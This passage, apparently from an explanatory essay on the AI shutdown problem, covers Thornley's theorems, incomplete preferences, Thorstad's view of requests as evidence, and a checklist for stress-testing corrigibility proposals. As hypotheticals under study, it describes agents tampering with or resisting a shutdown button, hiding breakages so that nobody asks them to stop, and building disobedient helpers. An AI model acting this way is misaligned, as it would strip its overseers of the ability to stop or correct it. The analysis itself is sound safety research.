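The compensated agent violates Option Set Independence. The value it gives to a shutdown depends on what else it could have done, so the same shutdown is worth 100 points on a normal day and 300 after a large new order. Thornley thinks this approach has some promise but cites the faults that Soares and colleagues found in it.

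His own response is to give up Completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can have what he calls a preferential gap between two prospects: it neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Unlike indifference, a gap can remain when one prospect improves slightly. Suppose an agent has no preference between packing three crates before an early shutdown and packing ten in a full day. If it finds these equally good, adding a fourth crate to the first option makes it prefer that option, but if it has a preferential gap, it can still have no preference.

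If its preferences have gaps, the fact-finding agent can lack a preference in all 36 pairs while still preferring more facts to fewer within runs of the same length. The first theorem then has no preference to apply to. This pattern of preferences is the basis of Thornley's proposal for agents that ignore the odds of an early shutdown.

### Requests as evidence

Thorstad accepts the theorem but argues that its implications change once the model includes people's requests. In this richer model, people may ask the agent to shut down before it chooses whether to tamper. He compares the agent to a dog that finds something unpleasant on a walk and wants to eat it, but prefers to drop it once someone tells it to.

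A request could change the agent's preference by changing its beliefs. Suppose U_N gives 100 points for a day's work and subtracts 1,000 if the work causes serious harm. If the agent thinks the chance of harm is 1%, continuing is worth 90 points and shutting down is worth 0. If a request raises that chance to 20%, continuing is worth −100, so the agent prefers to shut down. This agent can satisfy all six of Thornley's conditions. The theorem still applies to it, but implies that after the request it will try to get the button pressed. The agent also has no reason to silence people beforehand, because it would lose a useful warning.

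An agent that cares about respecting requests to stop rejects Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, at least after somebody has made such a request. If nobody has asked it to stop, it may consider two histories equally good even if it tampers with the button in only one of them. Once somebody has asked, it considers the history in which it resists worse.

Thornley agrees that this is a natural condition to drop. He defends it on the grounds that developers can't yet be confident that an aversion to tampering is general or strong enough. The third theorem makes this more worrying, since a patient agent may give up a lot to find a method that its training didn't cover. Thorstad replies that developers need to train this aversion only if agents would otherwise be disposed to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always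 do what people want, but an agent can fall well short of that without ignoring an emphatic warning of disaster.

If the warehouse designer applied this idea by adding to the crate count a term for respecting shutdown requests, Thornley's two worries would apply again, because the designer would have to weight the term against the crates and define resistance. An agent that respects requests only after people make them can also still hide its breakages so that nobody makes one.

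### A checklist for new proposals

1. **Work out how the rule ranks first actions.** If it ranks them by expected U_N given no press, the agent will build the arm that presses the button on bad news, as the answer to Tegmark's question shows.
2. **Find the definition of tampering.** *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* implies that a solution needs one. Try an action the designer didn't foresee, such as packing fragile goods while the staff are at lunch.
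3. **Rescale U_S.** Double it, then add a constant. If the first action changes, the shutdown payoff is subject to the thresholds in Theorems 1 and 2.
4. **Offer two kinds of trade.** First offer the paperclip bet, then an action that is worse by U_N with or without a press but changes the odds. By *An Impossibility Proof*, a consistent agent must go wrong on some trade of one kind or the other, so find out how much it can lose.
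5. **Make tampering free.** If the agent prefers either outcome and still leaves the button alone, identify which of Thornley's six conditions it breaks, and check that it can still do useful work.
6. **Remove harm and people's wishes from U_N.** If the agent stops cooperating, the proposal depends on Thorstad's replies and won't protect against a U_N that leaves those things out.
7. **Let the agent build a helper.** Make the stop signal lower U_N slightly, as in Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper, and see whether the agent includes it. The later results don't test this. *Only a hack* simply suggests adding the creation of disobedient helpers to the list of forbidden actions.
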